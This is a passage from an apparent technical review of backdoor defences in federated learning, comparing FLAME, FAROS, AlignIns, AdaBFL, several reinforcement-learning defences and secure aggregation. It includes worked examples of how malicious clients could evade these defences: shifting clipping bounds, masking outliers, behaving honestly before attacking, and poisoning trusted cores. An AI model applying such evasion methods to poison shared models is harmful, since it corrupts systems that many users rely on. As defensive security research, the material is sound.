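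FLAME's filtering, clipping and noise complement each other in easier conditions. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone had to reach a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping restored accuracy to 100%. But when honest and malicious updates overlap, FLAME depends on clipping and noise, which work only if a malicious update of ordinary length is too weak to survive them. An attacker who optimises the update within the permitted length may be able to make it strong enough.

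### FAROS: adjusting sensitivity to the spread of updates

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) builds on an earlier defence called Scope, which exaggerates the largest parameters of each update before clustering to make a hidden backdoor easier to see. Scope exaggerates them by the same amount every round. If that amount is too high, unusual honest clients look malicious, and if it is too low, a subtle backdoor stays hidden. FAROS instead sets the amount each round from the spread of the updates.

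The server first normalises the updates, giving vectors $g_i$, and computes their average $\bar g$. It then measures how unevenly they lie around that average:

$$D_t = \operatorname{Var}_i\left(1 - \cos(g_i, \bar g)\right)$$

The spread determines an exponent $\varphi_t$, which the server applies to each parameter $j$ while preserving its sign:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t}, \qquad g_{ij} \leftarrow \operatorname{sgn}(g_{ij})\,|g_{ij}|^{\varphi_t}$$

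Here $\varphi_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ are preset. An exponent of 2 turns normalised parameters of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.81 and 0.09, which raises their ratio from three to nine. An exponent of 1 leaves them unchanged. When updates look alike, FAROS uses a larger exponent to exaggerate differences strongly, on the assumption that any attack must then be stealthy. It exaggerates them little when updates differ, since that variation may come from non-IID data.

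Next, the server adds up each client's cosine distances to all the others and takes the $l$ clients with the smallest totals as a trusted core. It averages the core clients' vectors, keeps the $m$ clients nearest to that average, and adds the plain average of those $m$ clients' original updates to the model. An average of several vectors is harder to corrupt than the single update from which Scope begins its clustering, where one bad choice can skew the whole procedure.

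Hu and colleagues simulated 200 clients with non-IID data, and the server picked 20 of them each round. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 300. The table gives attack success rates for three attacks. Edge-case PGD is a version of the edge-case attack that keeps the malicious model within a small distance of the global one. The Weak-DP defence clips updates and adds a little noise.

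| Dataset and defence | Model replacement | Constrain-and-scale | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 65.2% | 13.9% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 26.8% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Weak-DP | 19.1% | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Scope | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FAROS | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| EMNIST, plain averaging | 95.7% | 53.2% | 88.4% |
| EMNIST, Multi-Krum | 35.9% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
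| EMNIST, Weak-DP | 9.2% | 51.5% | 85.0% |
| EMNIST, Scope | 5.7% | 4.8% | 16.1% |
| EMNIST, FAROS | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Accuracy with FAROS was at most 2.3 percentage points below that of plain averaging. The improvement over Multi-Krum and Weak-DP is large. The improvement over Scope, which would justify the adaptive parts, is much less certain because the paper's text and table give different results. For edge-case PGD on EMNIST, the text gives attack success rates of 5.8% with FAROS and 6.1% with Scope, a gap of 0.3 points, while the gap in the table is twelve points. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate with FAROS is 4.7% in the text and 2.7% in the table.

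Hu and colleagues also tested the two new parts separately on CIFAR-10. Against edge-case PGD, the attack success rate was 6.0% with Scope, 8.2% with only the adaptive exponent added, and 6.9% with only the trusted core added. With both added, it was 4.4% according to the table and 5.4% according to the text. The adaptive exponent alone made the defence worse, but differences of this size are hard to interpret because Scope's own result for this attack was 5.1% in the main comparison.

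FAROS was motivated by an attacker who alternates between stealthy and aggressive updates, but none of the tests includes such an attacker. Hu and colleagues used three existing attacks with the settings from the Scope paper.

The spread measure also has a flaw that matters for non-IID data. $D_t$ is the variance of the distances, so it is low whenever all clients are equally far from the average, even if they disagree completely. Twenty updates of equal length at right angles to one another would give a spread of zero, the same as twenty identical updates. FAROS would then exaggerate their differences by the maximum amount, although it is designed to be cautious when clients disagree. This extreme case may be rare, since Hu and colleagues report lower attack success for FAROS than for Scope on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, and about the same on EMNIST.

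### AlignIns: directions and signs

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) compares each client with two common reference points instead of comparing clients in pairs. Its method, AlignIns, first measures the cosine similarity between a client's update and the current global model. Next, it finds whether most clients increased or decreased each parameter. The server then takes the 30% of parameters that a client changed most and calculates the share on which the client agrees with the majority. A client that agrees on 240 of its 300 largest changes scores 0.8. Restricting the check to large changes keeps millions of unimportant parameters from obscuring the signal.

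The server converts both scores into distances from the median, measured in standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{median}(x)}{\operatorname{sd}(x)}$$

It rejects a client if either $z_i$ lies outside a preset radius, 1 by default. The radius is fixed, but the median and standard deviation change with each round's updates. The server then clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

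A radius of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, about 32% would fall outside it on each check. If the two checks were also independent, the server would reject about 53% of honest clients even with no attacker present. Accuracy falls only slightly when clients hold similar data. With CIFAR-10 data spread evenly across clients, it was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging.

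Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. With evenly spread data, attack success under their defence averaged 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100 across three attacks, compared with 61.7% and 97.5% under plain averaging. A filter that removed every malicious update and no honest ones would have reduced attack success to 2.1% and 0.6%. In a larger simulation, with 20 of 100 clients selected per round, attack success was 0.9% on evenly spread data and 1.9% on non-IID data.

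AlignIns's advantage over robust learning rate in labelling triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly is about ten percentage points, not the 50 the paper reports. The paper gives robust learning rate an average of 35.9%, but the six results behind that figure average 75.3%.

The non-IID results also show that AlignIns, like FLAME, relies heavily on clipping when honest clients differ from one another. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, an ordinary fixed-trigger attack succeeded 94.1% of the time when the server checked only signs, 77.6% when it checked only overall direction, and 47.0% when it checked both. Adding clipping to the median length reduced the success rate to 1.7%. On IID data, where honest clients resemble one another, all four versions kept it below 4%.

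Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared distance between the output of AlignIns and the average of the honest updates. The bound holds if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and the radii are wide enough for at least $n - 2m$ clients to survive, where $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious ones. In their main tests, that means 12 of 20 clients. The bound includes a term for how much honest clients differ, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of attackers. With 20 clients, that factor is at least 2.7 for four malicious clients and at least 12 for six. The bound is therefore loosest when the data are very non-IID and attackers are numerous. It also limits distance rather than attack success, and a backdoor can enter through a small change to the model.

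### AdaBFL: reweighting several defences

Trimmed mean and Krum failed against different attacks in the BackFed tests, which suggests using several rules and shifting between them. Tang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *AdaBFL*, propose a three-layer defence that adjusts the weights of different defence algorithms during training. In the simplest form of such a scheme, the server runs several rules on the same updates and blends their outputs:

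$$\Delta^t = \sum_j w_j^t\, A_j(\Delta_1^t, \dots, \Delta_n^t)$$

Here $A_j$ is a rule and $w_j^t$ is its weight in round $t$. Blending reduces but does not remove the harm from a rule that fails. If a rule with a weight of 0.2 selects a malicious update of length 5, the blend still contains a malicious change of length 1.

Tang and colleagues prove that training converges on non-IID data, and their defence requires no dataset on the server. Their main results are error rates, including 25.7% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Error rates are a suitable measure for attacks that try to ruin a model, but they are of little use for measuring backdoors.

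### What the server must see

These defences need different information, which affects how easily a system could run them on hidden updates.

| Defence | What the server must see | Limit on malicious clients | Why non-IID data causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Pairwise cosine distances and norms | Under half of those in the round | Honest clients with unusual data fall outside the majority group |
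| FAROS | Every parameter of every update | Under half of those in the round | Unusual clients lie far from the trusted core, and the server always keeps the same number |
| AlignIns | Signs and sizes of individual parameters | Under a third, for the proof | Honest clients disagree with the majority's signs |
| AdaBFL | Whatever the rules it combines need | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules |

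FLAME is the least demanding of these defences to compute privately. The server uses the distances between client updates and the updates' norms to decide which clients to accept and how much to shrink each update, and then needs only the weighted sum. Nguyen and colleagues used this structure to build a private version that runs on two non-colluding servers. FAROS needs more than the distances between the original updates, because it raises every parameter to a power before comparing clients.

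The limits on malicious clients apply to the clients selected in each round, not to the whole population. If 30% of a very large population is malicious and the server picks 20 clients at random each round, malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about 1.7% of rounds, or eight or nine rounds out of 500. In those rounds, the attacker may control both the median length and the majority group. With 20% malicious, this would probably not happen at all in 500 rounds. A defence that requires malicious clients to be under half of each round's selection therefore needs their share of the population to be well below half.

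### How malicious clients move the threshold

An attacker can influence FLAME's clipping bound, although Nguyen and colleagues state that it cannot. The bound is the median update length, which stays within the range of honest lengths while honest clients are in the majority, but the attacker can affect where in that range it falls. If three honest updates have lengths 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, two malicious clients can raise the median to 1.2 by sending long updates or lower it to 1.0 by sending short ones, which makes little difference. If the honest lengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 4.0, the same two clients can raise the bound to 4.0, four times the honest median. Non-IID data therefore gives the attacker more room to move the bound, because it spreads out the honest lengths.

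FLAME and AlignIns also take the median over different sets of updates. AlignIns uses only the survivors, on the assumption that most of them are honest. FLAME includes rejected updates too, in case the filter has removed honest clients. FLAME's test with 80 malicious clients shows why this precaution can matter. About two thirds of the survivors were malicious, so they would have controlled a median taken over survivors alone.

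A more serious weakness of AlignIns is that it measures spread by the standard deviation, which a single extreme value can inflate. For example, if eight honest clients score between 0.58 and 0.62 and two malicious clients both score 0.66, the malicious scores are about two standard deviations from the median, so the server rejects both. If one malicious client scores 0 instead, the standard deviation becomes roughly seven times as large. The server rejects that client but accepts the other, whose score is now only 0.3 standard deviations from the median. Statisticians call this masking. The usual remedy is to measure spread by the median distance from the median, which barely changes when one value is extreme. This example is a hypothetical calculation, not a measured attack, and an attacker would need to distort both of AlignIns's checks at once.

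FAROS is vulnerable to the same problem because it calculates the spread before it removes any clients. With 19 updates at a distance of 0.1 from the average, one at 1.9, and illustrative settings of $\varphi_{\max} = 3$ and $\kappa = 10$, the outlier lowers the exponent from 3 to about 1.4. FAROS will easily reject the outlier, but the lower sensitivity still applies to every other client in that round. Recalculating the spread after a first pass of filtering would reduce this effect.

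The choice of core can fail even when most clients are honest. Suppose eight of 20 clients are malicious and send identical updates, each at a distance of 0.8 from every honest one. If honest updates are 0.1 apart, each honest client's total distance is 7.5 and each malicious client's is 9.6, so the core is honest. If non-IID data puts honest updates 0.8 apart, the honest total rises to 15.2 while the malicious total remains 9.6, and a core of eight or fewer members is entirely malicious. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where malicious updates resembled one another more than honest ones did.

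AdaBFL has no server dataset, so any evidence about which rule is working presumably comes from the clients. An attacker could therefore try to shift weight towards the rule that suits the attack.

A server with an outside reference can avoid judging clients only against one another. In *FL-OA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise existing defences for assuming an honest majority and for neglecting the differences between honest updates. In their method, the server works with a third-party organisation that holds clean reference data and audits the updates. This requires a trustworthy auditor with suitable data, which is a strong assumption, although they describe the method as avoiding such assumptions.

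### Independent tests

Of these four methods, FLAME has the clearest independent evidence, which is less favourable than the original results from Nguyen and colleagues. The adaptive attack of Fenaux and colleagues defeated it, and in Chen and colleagues' tests on language models it mostly flagged honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues had tested FLAME against attacks designed to evade it, including disguised updates and several backdoors at once, and reported zero success. The difference probably comes from the attacks, since Nguyen and colleagues tried a few chosen strategies and calculated none of them from the honest updates.

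A failed retest does not always count against the defence. A team studying graph neural networks, which process data about linked items, claimed that its attack bypassed FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the team had implemented only the clustering step and later corrected the claim. Clustering alone also failed in FLAME's own tests, so a fair retest has to include clipping and noise.

The favourable results for FAROS, AlignIns and AdaBFL come from the defences' own designers. Such results can be much worse when another team runs the tests. Xu and colleagues tested Multi-Metrics, which automatically adjusts the weights of its three distance measures, and found average attack success of 61.1% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as under plain averaging. They were promoting a rival method, so their test was not neutral either, but Fenaux and colleagues, who had no competing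 filter, also defeated Multi-Metrics.

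## Defences that learn how to respond

In some newer defences, the server learns from the effects of its responses. Each round, it observes the updates, chooses a response, measures the effect on the model and uses that measurement to choose better in later rounds. By contrast, a server that only recalculates its threshold each round follows a formula chosen in advance and never checks whether the formula worked. The newer defences use methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward.

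The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the option it picked. In a contextual bandit, it first sees information about current conditions. Bandits count only the immediate reward, whereas full reinforcement learning also counts later effects. Those effects matter here because a backdoor can outlast the attack by hundreds of rounds. In either version, the agent learns only what the reward measures, so a backdoor defence needs a reward that falls when a backdoor enters the model.

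### FedStrategist: a bandit that picks the rule

Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, use a contextual bandit to choose between plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median and Krum in every round. The server first summarises the updates in three signals:

- the variance of their lengths, which rises when a few updates are much longer than the rest
- the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates, which falls when clients disagree about direction
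- the length of the average update, which shows how far the clients together would move the model

An earlier defence called SARA used a bandit without such signals, so it could learn which rule did best on average but could not react to a particular round.

The agent chooses its rule with an algorithm called LinUCB:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\left(x_t^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top A_a^{-1}x_t}\right)$$

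The vector $x_t$ holds the three signals, and $\hat\theta_a$ holds the weights the agent has learned for rule $a$. Their product is the predicted reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by the preset number $\alpha$. The matrix $A_a$ records the conditions in which the agent has already tried the rule, so the bonus is large when the agent has rarely tried it in similar conditions.

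Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0.03 for averaging and 0.02 for the median, and adds bonuses of 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. It picks the median, which totals 0.05 against 0.04 for averaging. Each trial of the median shrinks its bonus, so the agent will stop choosing it unless the rewards turn out well.

After the round, the agent receives the gain in accuracy minus a charge for the rule it used:

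$$R_t = (\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}) - \lambda C_a$$

The cost $C_a$ is 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The server measures accuracy on its own small validation set, so FedStrategist needs clean reference data.

### What the bandit learned

Haque and colleagues tested FedStrategist on general poisoning, in which malicious clients try to reduce the model's accuracy. They did not test backdoors or measure an attack success rate. Twenty clients, five of them malicious, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10. In the standard attack, a malicious client multiplies its honest update by a large factor, such as five. In the stealth attack, it gives its update the same length as the average honest one. The table shows final accuracy.

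| Rule | Strongly non-IID, standard attack | Moderately non-IID, stealth attack | Nearly IID, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 20.2% | 39.4% | 43.3% |
| Median | 27.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 21.4% | 40.0% |
| FedStrategist | 28.7% | 38.8% | 44.3% |

FedStrategist came first or close to first in all three tests, which is useful if the operator does not know what conditions to expect. But it clearly beat every fixed rule only in the first test, where it led the median by just 1.4 percentage points. Haque and colleagues set up the third test to favour Krum and call Krum the "clear champion" there, although it finished last.

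They also claim that under the stealth attack the agent learned a cautious policy that protected the model's integrity. In their own figures, however, it chose plain averaging, the undefended option, in 92% to 94% of rounds at every setting of $\lambda$. The reward probably explains this. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty for using the median is 0.15 larger than for averaging. If accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, the median would have to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points more than averaging in a single round to be worth choosing. Under plain averaging, accuracy rose by roughly 0.4 points per round.

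The same formula undermines the claim that $\lambda$ adjusts how much risk the agent takes. Haque and colleagues call a high value "risk-averse", but raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty for the robust rules' computing time and so pushes the agent towards averaging. Penalising computing time is reasonable in itself, but an operator worried about attacks would need to set $\lambda$ low.

Averaging was also the most accurate rule under the stealth attack. Haque and colleagues conclude that the attack secretly compromised the averaged model, but they measured no harm that would show this. The attack may have been weak. If it starts from an honest update, as the standard attack does, rescaling that update to an ordinary length leaves it nearly honest.

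Another difficulty is that the agent must try a rule to learn how well it works. At three of the four cost settings, it used Krum in 2% of 75 rounds, too few to learn how three signals predict Krum's reward. Trying averaging is risky because a single scaled attack in a round that uses it could plant a backdoor.

### Tracking trust in each client

FedStrategist applies one rule to all clients. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) instead has the server decide how far to trust each client. The server cannot see whether a client is malicious, so it must act on an inferred belief about that hidden state. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

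For each client, the server calculates the cosine similarity between the client's submission and the global model, how far the submission's length is from the median, and how much it changes accuracy on the server's validation set. It then applies Bayes' rule to update the probability $b_i^t$ that client $i$ has hidden state $s_i$, which is either honest or malicious:

$$b_i^t \propto P(o_i^t \mid s_i)\, b_i^{t-1}$$

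Here $o_i^t$ is the new evidence. Suppose the server starts with a 20% belief that a client is malicious, and then sees evidence three times as likely from a malicious client as from an honest one. Its belief rises to 43%, and then to 69% after a second round of equally strong evidence. Repeated weak signals can therefore produce a strong belief, provided that they are right more often than wrong.

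The client's trust score, which multiplies its weight in the average, changes with an anomaly score $A_i$ and a measure of useful contribution $C_i$:

$$T_i^{t+1} = T_i^t\,(1 - 0.3\,A_i + 0.2\,C_i)$$

With $A_i = 0.5$ and $C_i = 0.25$, trust falls by a tenth in one round and to about 35% of its starting value after ten rounds.

A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action, then decides whether to increase, reduce or hold each client's trust. During training, its target for an action is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times its estimated value for the best next action. The factor of 0.9 compounds at each step, so a consequence 50 steps later has about half a percent of its full weight, although a backdoor may take that many rounds to build up.

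The reward adds validation accuracy to a score for correctly penalising malicious clients, then subtracts penalties for wrongly reducing trust in honest clients and for the attack success rate. This reward does respond to backdoors, but a server can calculate it only if it knows which clients are malicious and what the trigger is. A server that knew which clients were malicious could remove them. The agent would therefore have to learn in a simulation and then work without the reward.

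### Results for the trust-based agent

Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of whom took part in each round. One in five participants was malicious and put a small trigger on a tenth of its training images. After 50 rounds with the deep Q-network, the model reached 61.5% accuracy and the attack succeeded 41.4% of the time. With three alternative agents, one of which acted at random, accuracy reached only about 16%. The attack succeeded less often against these models, at 27% to 36%, but this is little evidence of a better defence because they had hardly learned to classify images.

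Palit concludes that the deep Q-network gives the best trade-off and substantially outperforms fixed robust rules. But the experiments include neither a fixed rule nor plain averaging for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 61.5% accuracy comes from the defence, or whether the defence reduced attack success at all.

The detection results suggest that it did little. Its AUC for telling malicious clients from honest ones was 0.53, barely better than guessing. AUC fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.50 in the last, while attack success rose from 1% to 43%. Accumulating evidence should have raised AUC and lowered attack success. It didn't, possibly because Palit chooses the malicious clients again each round by a "vulnerability score". If the role moved between clients, a client's past behaviour would be of little use in predicting its next update.

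The method did worse on non-IID data. On the most uneven split, the attack succeeded 61.1% of the time and accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 44.2% and 67.1% on nearly even data.

Palit also removed some of the signals to imitate secure aggregation. Attack success rose from 42.8% to 45.4% without the validation signal, and to 47.0% with only the direction signal. Accuracy hardly changed. But even the direction signal requires each client's own update, which secure aggregation hides. The test therefore shows the effect of having fewer signals when the server can still see every update.

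### Training against simulated attackers

A server can train on simulated attacks instead of real ones. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed this approach, and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. The server leads because an attacker may learn the defence before choosing how to attack. The server does not know the attacker's type, meaning its goal, method and settings, so it prepares for a range of types. Its policy is a neural network that uses part of the global model to set three numbers: a limit on update length, the share of extreme values to trim from each parameter, and the strength of a repair to the finished model. The repair either limits neuron activity or removes suspicious neurons.

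The defence works as follows.

1. The server builds a small simulated system with ten clients. It starts from 100 or 200 real images and uses a generative model to produce many more.
2. It samples several types of attacker. For each one, it adapts the defence policy slightly, then trains the attacker to do as well as possible against the adapted policy.
3. It updates the starting policy so that a little adaptation will work well against every type, and repeats the process for 100 iterations.
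4. In real training, it begins with that policy and continues to adjust it for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10.

The starting policy $\theta$ is the solution to

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\tau}\left[J_D\!\left(\theta + \eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\; \phi_\xi^*,\; \xi\right)\right]$$

Here $J_D$ is the defender's total reward, $\xi$ is the attacker's type, $\phi_\xi^*$ is the attacker's best response, and $\tau$ is a record of past rounds that the server uses to calculate the adjustment, with step size $\eta$. The formula measures a policy's performance after it has adapted, against an attacker who has also adapted.

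Both stages were necessary in tests against an attack designed to ruin the model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% with the simulated training alone, 37.6% with adaptation alone, and 68.6% in the main comparison, where the server used both.

The repair also offers limited protection during training. Each round, the server repairs a copy of the model to calculate the reward, but participants receive the repaired model only when training ends or they leave. A phone keyboard that uses each new version as it arrives would therefore be running an unrepaired model.

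### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that the simulated training reaches an approximate equilibrium. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and each iteration needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many iterations and sixteen times as many samples in each.

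The equilibrium is only first-order, so neither side can gain much from a small change to its policy, though a very different policy might still do much better. Pan and colleagues say they chose this weaker condition because a full equilibrium may not exist.

The proof also assumes that the game is strictly competitive, so that whatever helps the attacker hurts the defender in fixed proportion. This assumption fits an attacker who wants to ruin the model. Pan and colleagues state that backdoor attacks meet it too, but this is hard to reconcile with the defender's formal reward of low loss on ordinary data, since a backdoor can help the attacker without changing that loss. The proof concerns a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, whereas the experiments use Reptile, a version that omits them and needs less computation.

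The theorem does not bound attack success in a real system. A separate result bounds the difference between the defender's reward against an attack that the server did not simulate and its average reward against the simulated ones. This bound depends on the total variation distance between the sequences of events that the attacks produce, which is 0 if the sequences follow the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. Two attacks that differ a little in every round can be easy to tell apart after several hundred rounds, which puts the distance close to 1. The bound is then at least as large as the highest possible total reward, so it rules out no possible difference in reward. It is informative only for new attacks that closely resemble the simulated ones.

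### Results against known and unknown triggers

The main backdoor results come from a simpler version of the method, which Li and colleagues trained against fixed attacks. They used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. In one attack, five malicious clients used a single trigger, and in the other, 20 malicious clients each used part of the trigger. FLTrust weights clients by how closely their updates resemble the server's own.

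| Defence | Success, single trigger | Accuracy | Success, split trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 71.4% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| FLTrust | 100% | 71.5% | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| Norm clipping with median | 53.4% | 52.0% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| FLTrust with neuron clipping | 10.6% | 71.0% | 99.5% | 66.2% |
| Learned policy | 1.4% | 71.1% | 28.4% | 67.0% |

The learned policy did best against both attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. Neuron clipping with fixed settings worked well against one attack but failed against the other, which supports adjusting several settings together. However, the server had simulated both attacks, so the table shows only how well the policy handles familiar attacks.

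The full method trains against attackers that learn. On MNIST, it held such an attacker to a 21.0% success rate, compared with 99.0% under Krum and 89.9% under CRFL, which clips the model and adds noise. This is the best evidence for the game-theoretic approach, since the attacker had also learned how to evade the defence. Against the split trigger, the full method did no better than CRFL, with an attack success rate of 22.6% compared with CRFL's 21.5%.

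The defence performed much worse when the server did not know the trigger. Li and colleagues had the defence practise on CIFAR-10 against triggers from a generative model that searched for the most damaging patterns. The real attack used a fixed pattern, and its success rate still reached nearly 50% by the end of training, even though the server knew which label the attacker wanted. When the server knew the trigger but not the label, the defence was unstable because its policy sometimes protected the wrong label. The defence eliminated the backdoor only when the server knew both and had practised on the clients' real data. Li and colleagues accept that those conditions may not be practical.

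Training the server against the most damaging triggers therefore did not enable it to handle an ordinary one. The worst case is a useful standard if the other cases are milder versions of it, but triggers differ in kind. A policy that learns to suppress a faint pattern across the whole image will not necessarily suppress a small patch or a natural feature.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

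The single-trigger results show that accuracy is a poor reward for detecting backdoors. The CIFAR-10 model reached 70.8% accuracy with plain averaging and no attack, and 71.4% with a backdoor that worked every time. An agent rewarded for accuracy would have rated the compromised model slightly higher.

This follows from the attacker's aim. Pan and colleagues write the loss that a backdoor attacker tries to minimise as

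$$F'(w) = \lambda F(w, U) + (1-\lambda) F(w, U')$$

Here $F(w,U)$ is the model's loss on the clients' ordinary data, $F(w,U')$ is its loss on data with the trigger and the attacker's labels, and $\lambda$ now sets the balance between them. An honest client also tries to reduce the first term, so a successful attacker looks like a cooperative client to an agent that observes only accuracy.

An accuracy reward can train the agent to prefer an aggregation rule that admits backdoors. Suppose averaging raises accuracy by 0.4 points in a round but admits a backdoor, while the median raises it by 0.3 points and keeps the backdoor out. The agent will learn to prefer averaging, even if neither rule requires any computation, and longer training will strengthen that preference. FedStrategist's results on general poisoning are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle backdoors.

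A defender can try to add the missing information to the reward. Palit includes attack success, which a real server cannot measure. Li and colleagues use simulated triggers, with the limits described above. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, Pan and Tang (2026) instead look for side effects of the backdoor. They study decentralised federated learning, where there is no central server and each participant combines its neighbours' models with its own. A defending participant feeds private, random inputs into a neighbour's model and scores how unusual or unstable the model's outputs and internal activity are. A bandit then uses these scores to decide which neighbours to rely on.

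The defender can compute this reward without knowing the trigger, and the reward can change even when accuracy does not. However, it works only if the backdoor has visible side effects. An attacker who knows how the defender generates the test inputs could train the malicious model to behave normally on similar ones, even without seeing the particular inputs used. The defender also has to run each neighbour's complete model, so the privacy problem remains.

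### Behaving well before attacking

Any defence that uses clients' past behaviour gives attackers a reason to behave well at first. Palit wants evidence to accumulate so that a malicious client cannot remove suspicion with an occasional honest-looking update, but accumulated evidence can also protect a patient attacker. Suppose the server's initial belief that a client is malicious is 20%, and the client then sends ten honest updates, each half as likely to come from a malicious client as from an honest one. The belief falls to about 0.02%. It would then take 12 suspicious updates, each twice as likely to come from a malicious client, to bring the belief back up to 50%, whereas a scaled attack needs only one round.

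Every client in Palit's scheme starts with full trust rather than having to earn it, so a malicious client that has lost trust may be able to return under a new identity. Starting newcomers on low trust would help, but honest newcomers would then contribute little, and in a system with millions of phones, most participants would always be newcomers. The server could also give old evidence less weight to react faster to changes in behaviour, but past attacks would then stop counting against a client sooner.

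FedStrategist keeps no record of individual clients, but an attacker could still influence what it learns. If malicious clients behave honestly for many rounds, the agent receives good rewards for averaging, and its estimate of that reward becomes slow to change. LinUCB assumes a stable relationship between the signals and the reward, which an attacker can break at a chosen time. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee when this relationship changes. They also leave attackers who manipulate several signals at once to future work.

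The meta-Stackelberg defence has a related weakness because it adapts only for a set number of rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew this could wait until round 101, after the policy had adapted to honest clients. The policy could still respond to changes in the global model, but it would no longer learn from the attack. Li and colleagues also assume that simulated attackers choose each update based only on the current model, with no memory of how the server treated earlier updates. Their tests therefore provide little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who probes it and plans accordingly.

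### Reconstructing client data to improve the defence

To address the difficulty with unknown triggers, Li and colleagues developed a version of the defence that directly invades clients' privacy. While the policy adapts, the server runs gradient inversion on the updates to reconstruct 32 training images per round. It uses these images and its generated ones to search the global model for a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model choose a particular label. The server can then adapt the policy using a trigger closer to the real one.

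Li and colleagues report that this version reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70% and was more stable than the version without reconstruction. Reconstruction was easier in their setting than it would be in most deployed systems, because each client took only one local training step before sending its update.

The server may also need to invert gradients before the defence begins. The main text describes the server's initial images as a random sample of the clients' data, but an appendix describes 200 images that the server recovered by inverting gradients in the first 20 rounds. In a test on MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 89.5% with 100 initial images to 69.0% with 20. An operator who rejects inversion would therefore need another source of clean data.

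To protect clients, Li and colleagues blur, distort or add noise to the reconstructed images before using them. They argue that the server then learns only ambiguous data and that the method does not break the privacy conditions of federated learning. But the server makes these changes after it has reconstructed the images and denoised them to make them clearer. The changes may protect clients from someone who later obtains the server's practice data, but not from an honest-but-curious server, which already has the clearer images.

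## Secure aggregation and the defences that need only the sum

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which often lose their connection and can reach one another only through the server, and whose owners may pay for the data they send.

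### Masks that cancel

For each parameter, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its change and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels when the server adds the two masked values. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed modulus, like the hours on a clock, so the server can't learn anything about the original value from the masked one.

Suppose clients A, B and C want to change one parameter by 5, 7 and 3, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 85, and B and C share 22. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds a private mask, which matters if a client drops out.

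| Client | Change | Shared masks | Private mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40, +85 | +63 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −40, +22 | +35 | 24 |
| C | 3 | −85, −22 | +90 | 86 |

The values sent add up to 203, which wraps to 3. The shared masks cancel in this sum. At the end of the protocol, the server learns the private masks, which total 188, or 88 after wrapping. Subtracting 88 from 3 gives −85, which wraps to 15, the sum of the three changes.

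Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, so clients round them to whole numbers and, with a modulus of 100, write −3 as 97. The modulus has to be large enough that the true sum never wraps around. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DisAgg* that rounding hardly reduces accuracy if the modulus is at least $2^{32}$.

### Clients that drop out

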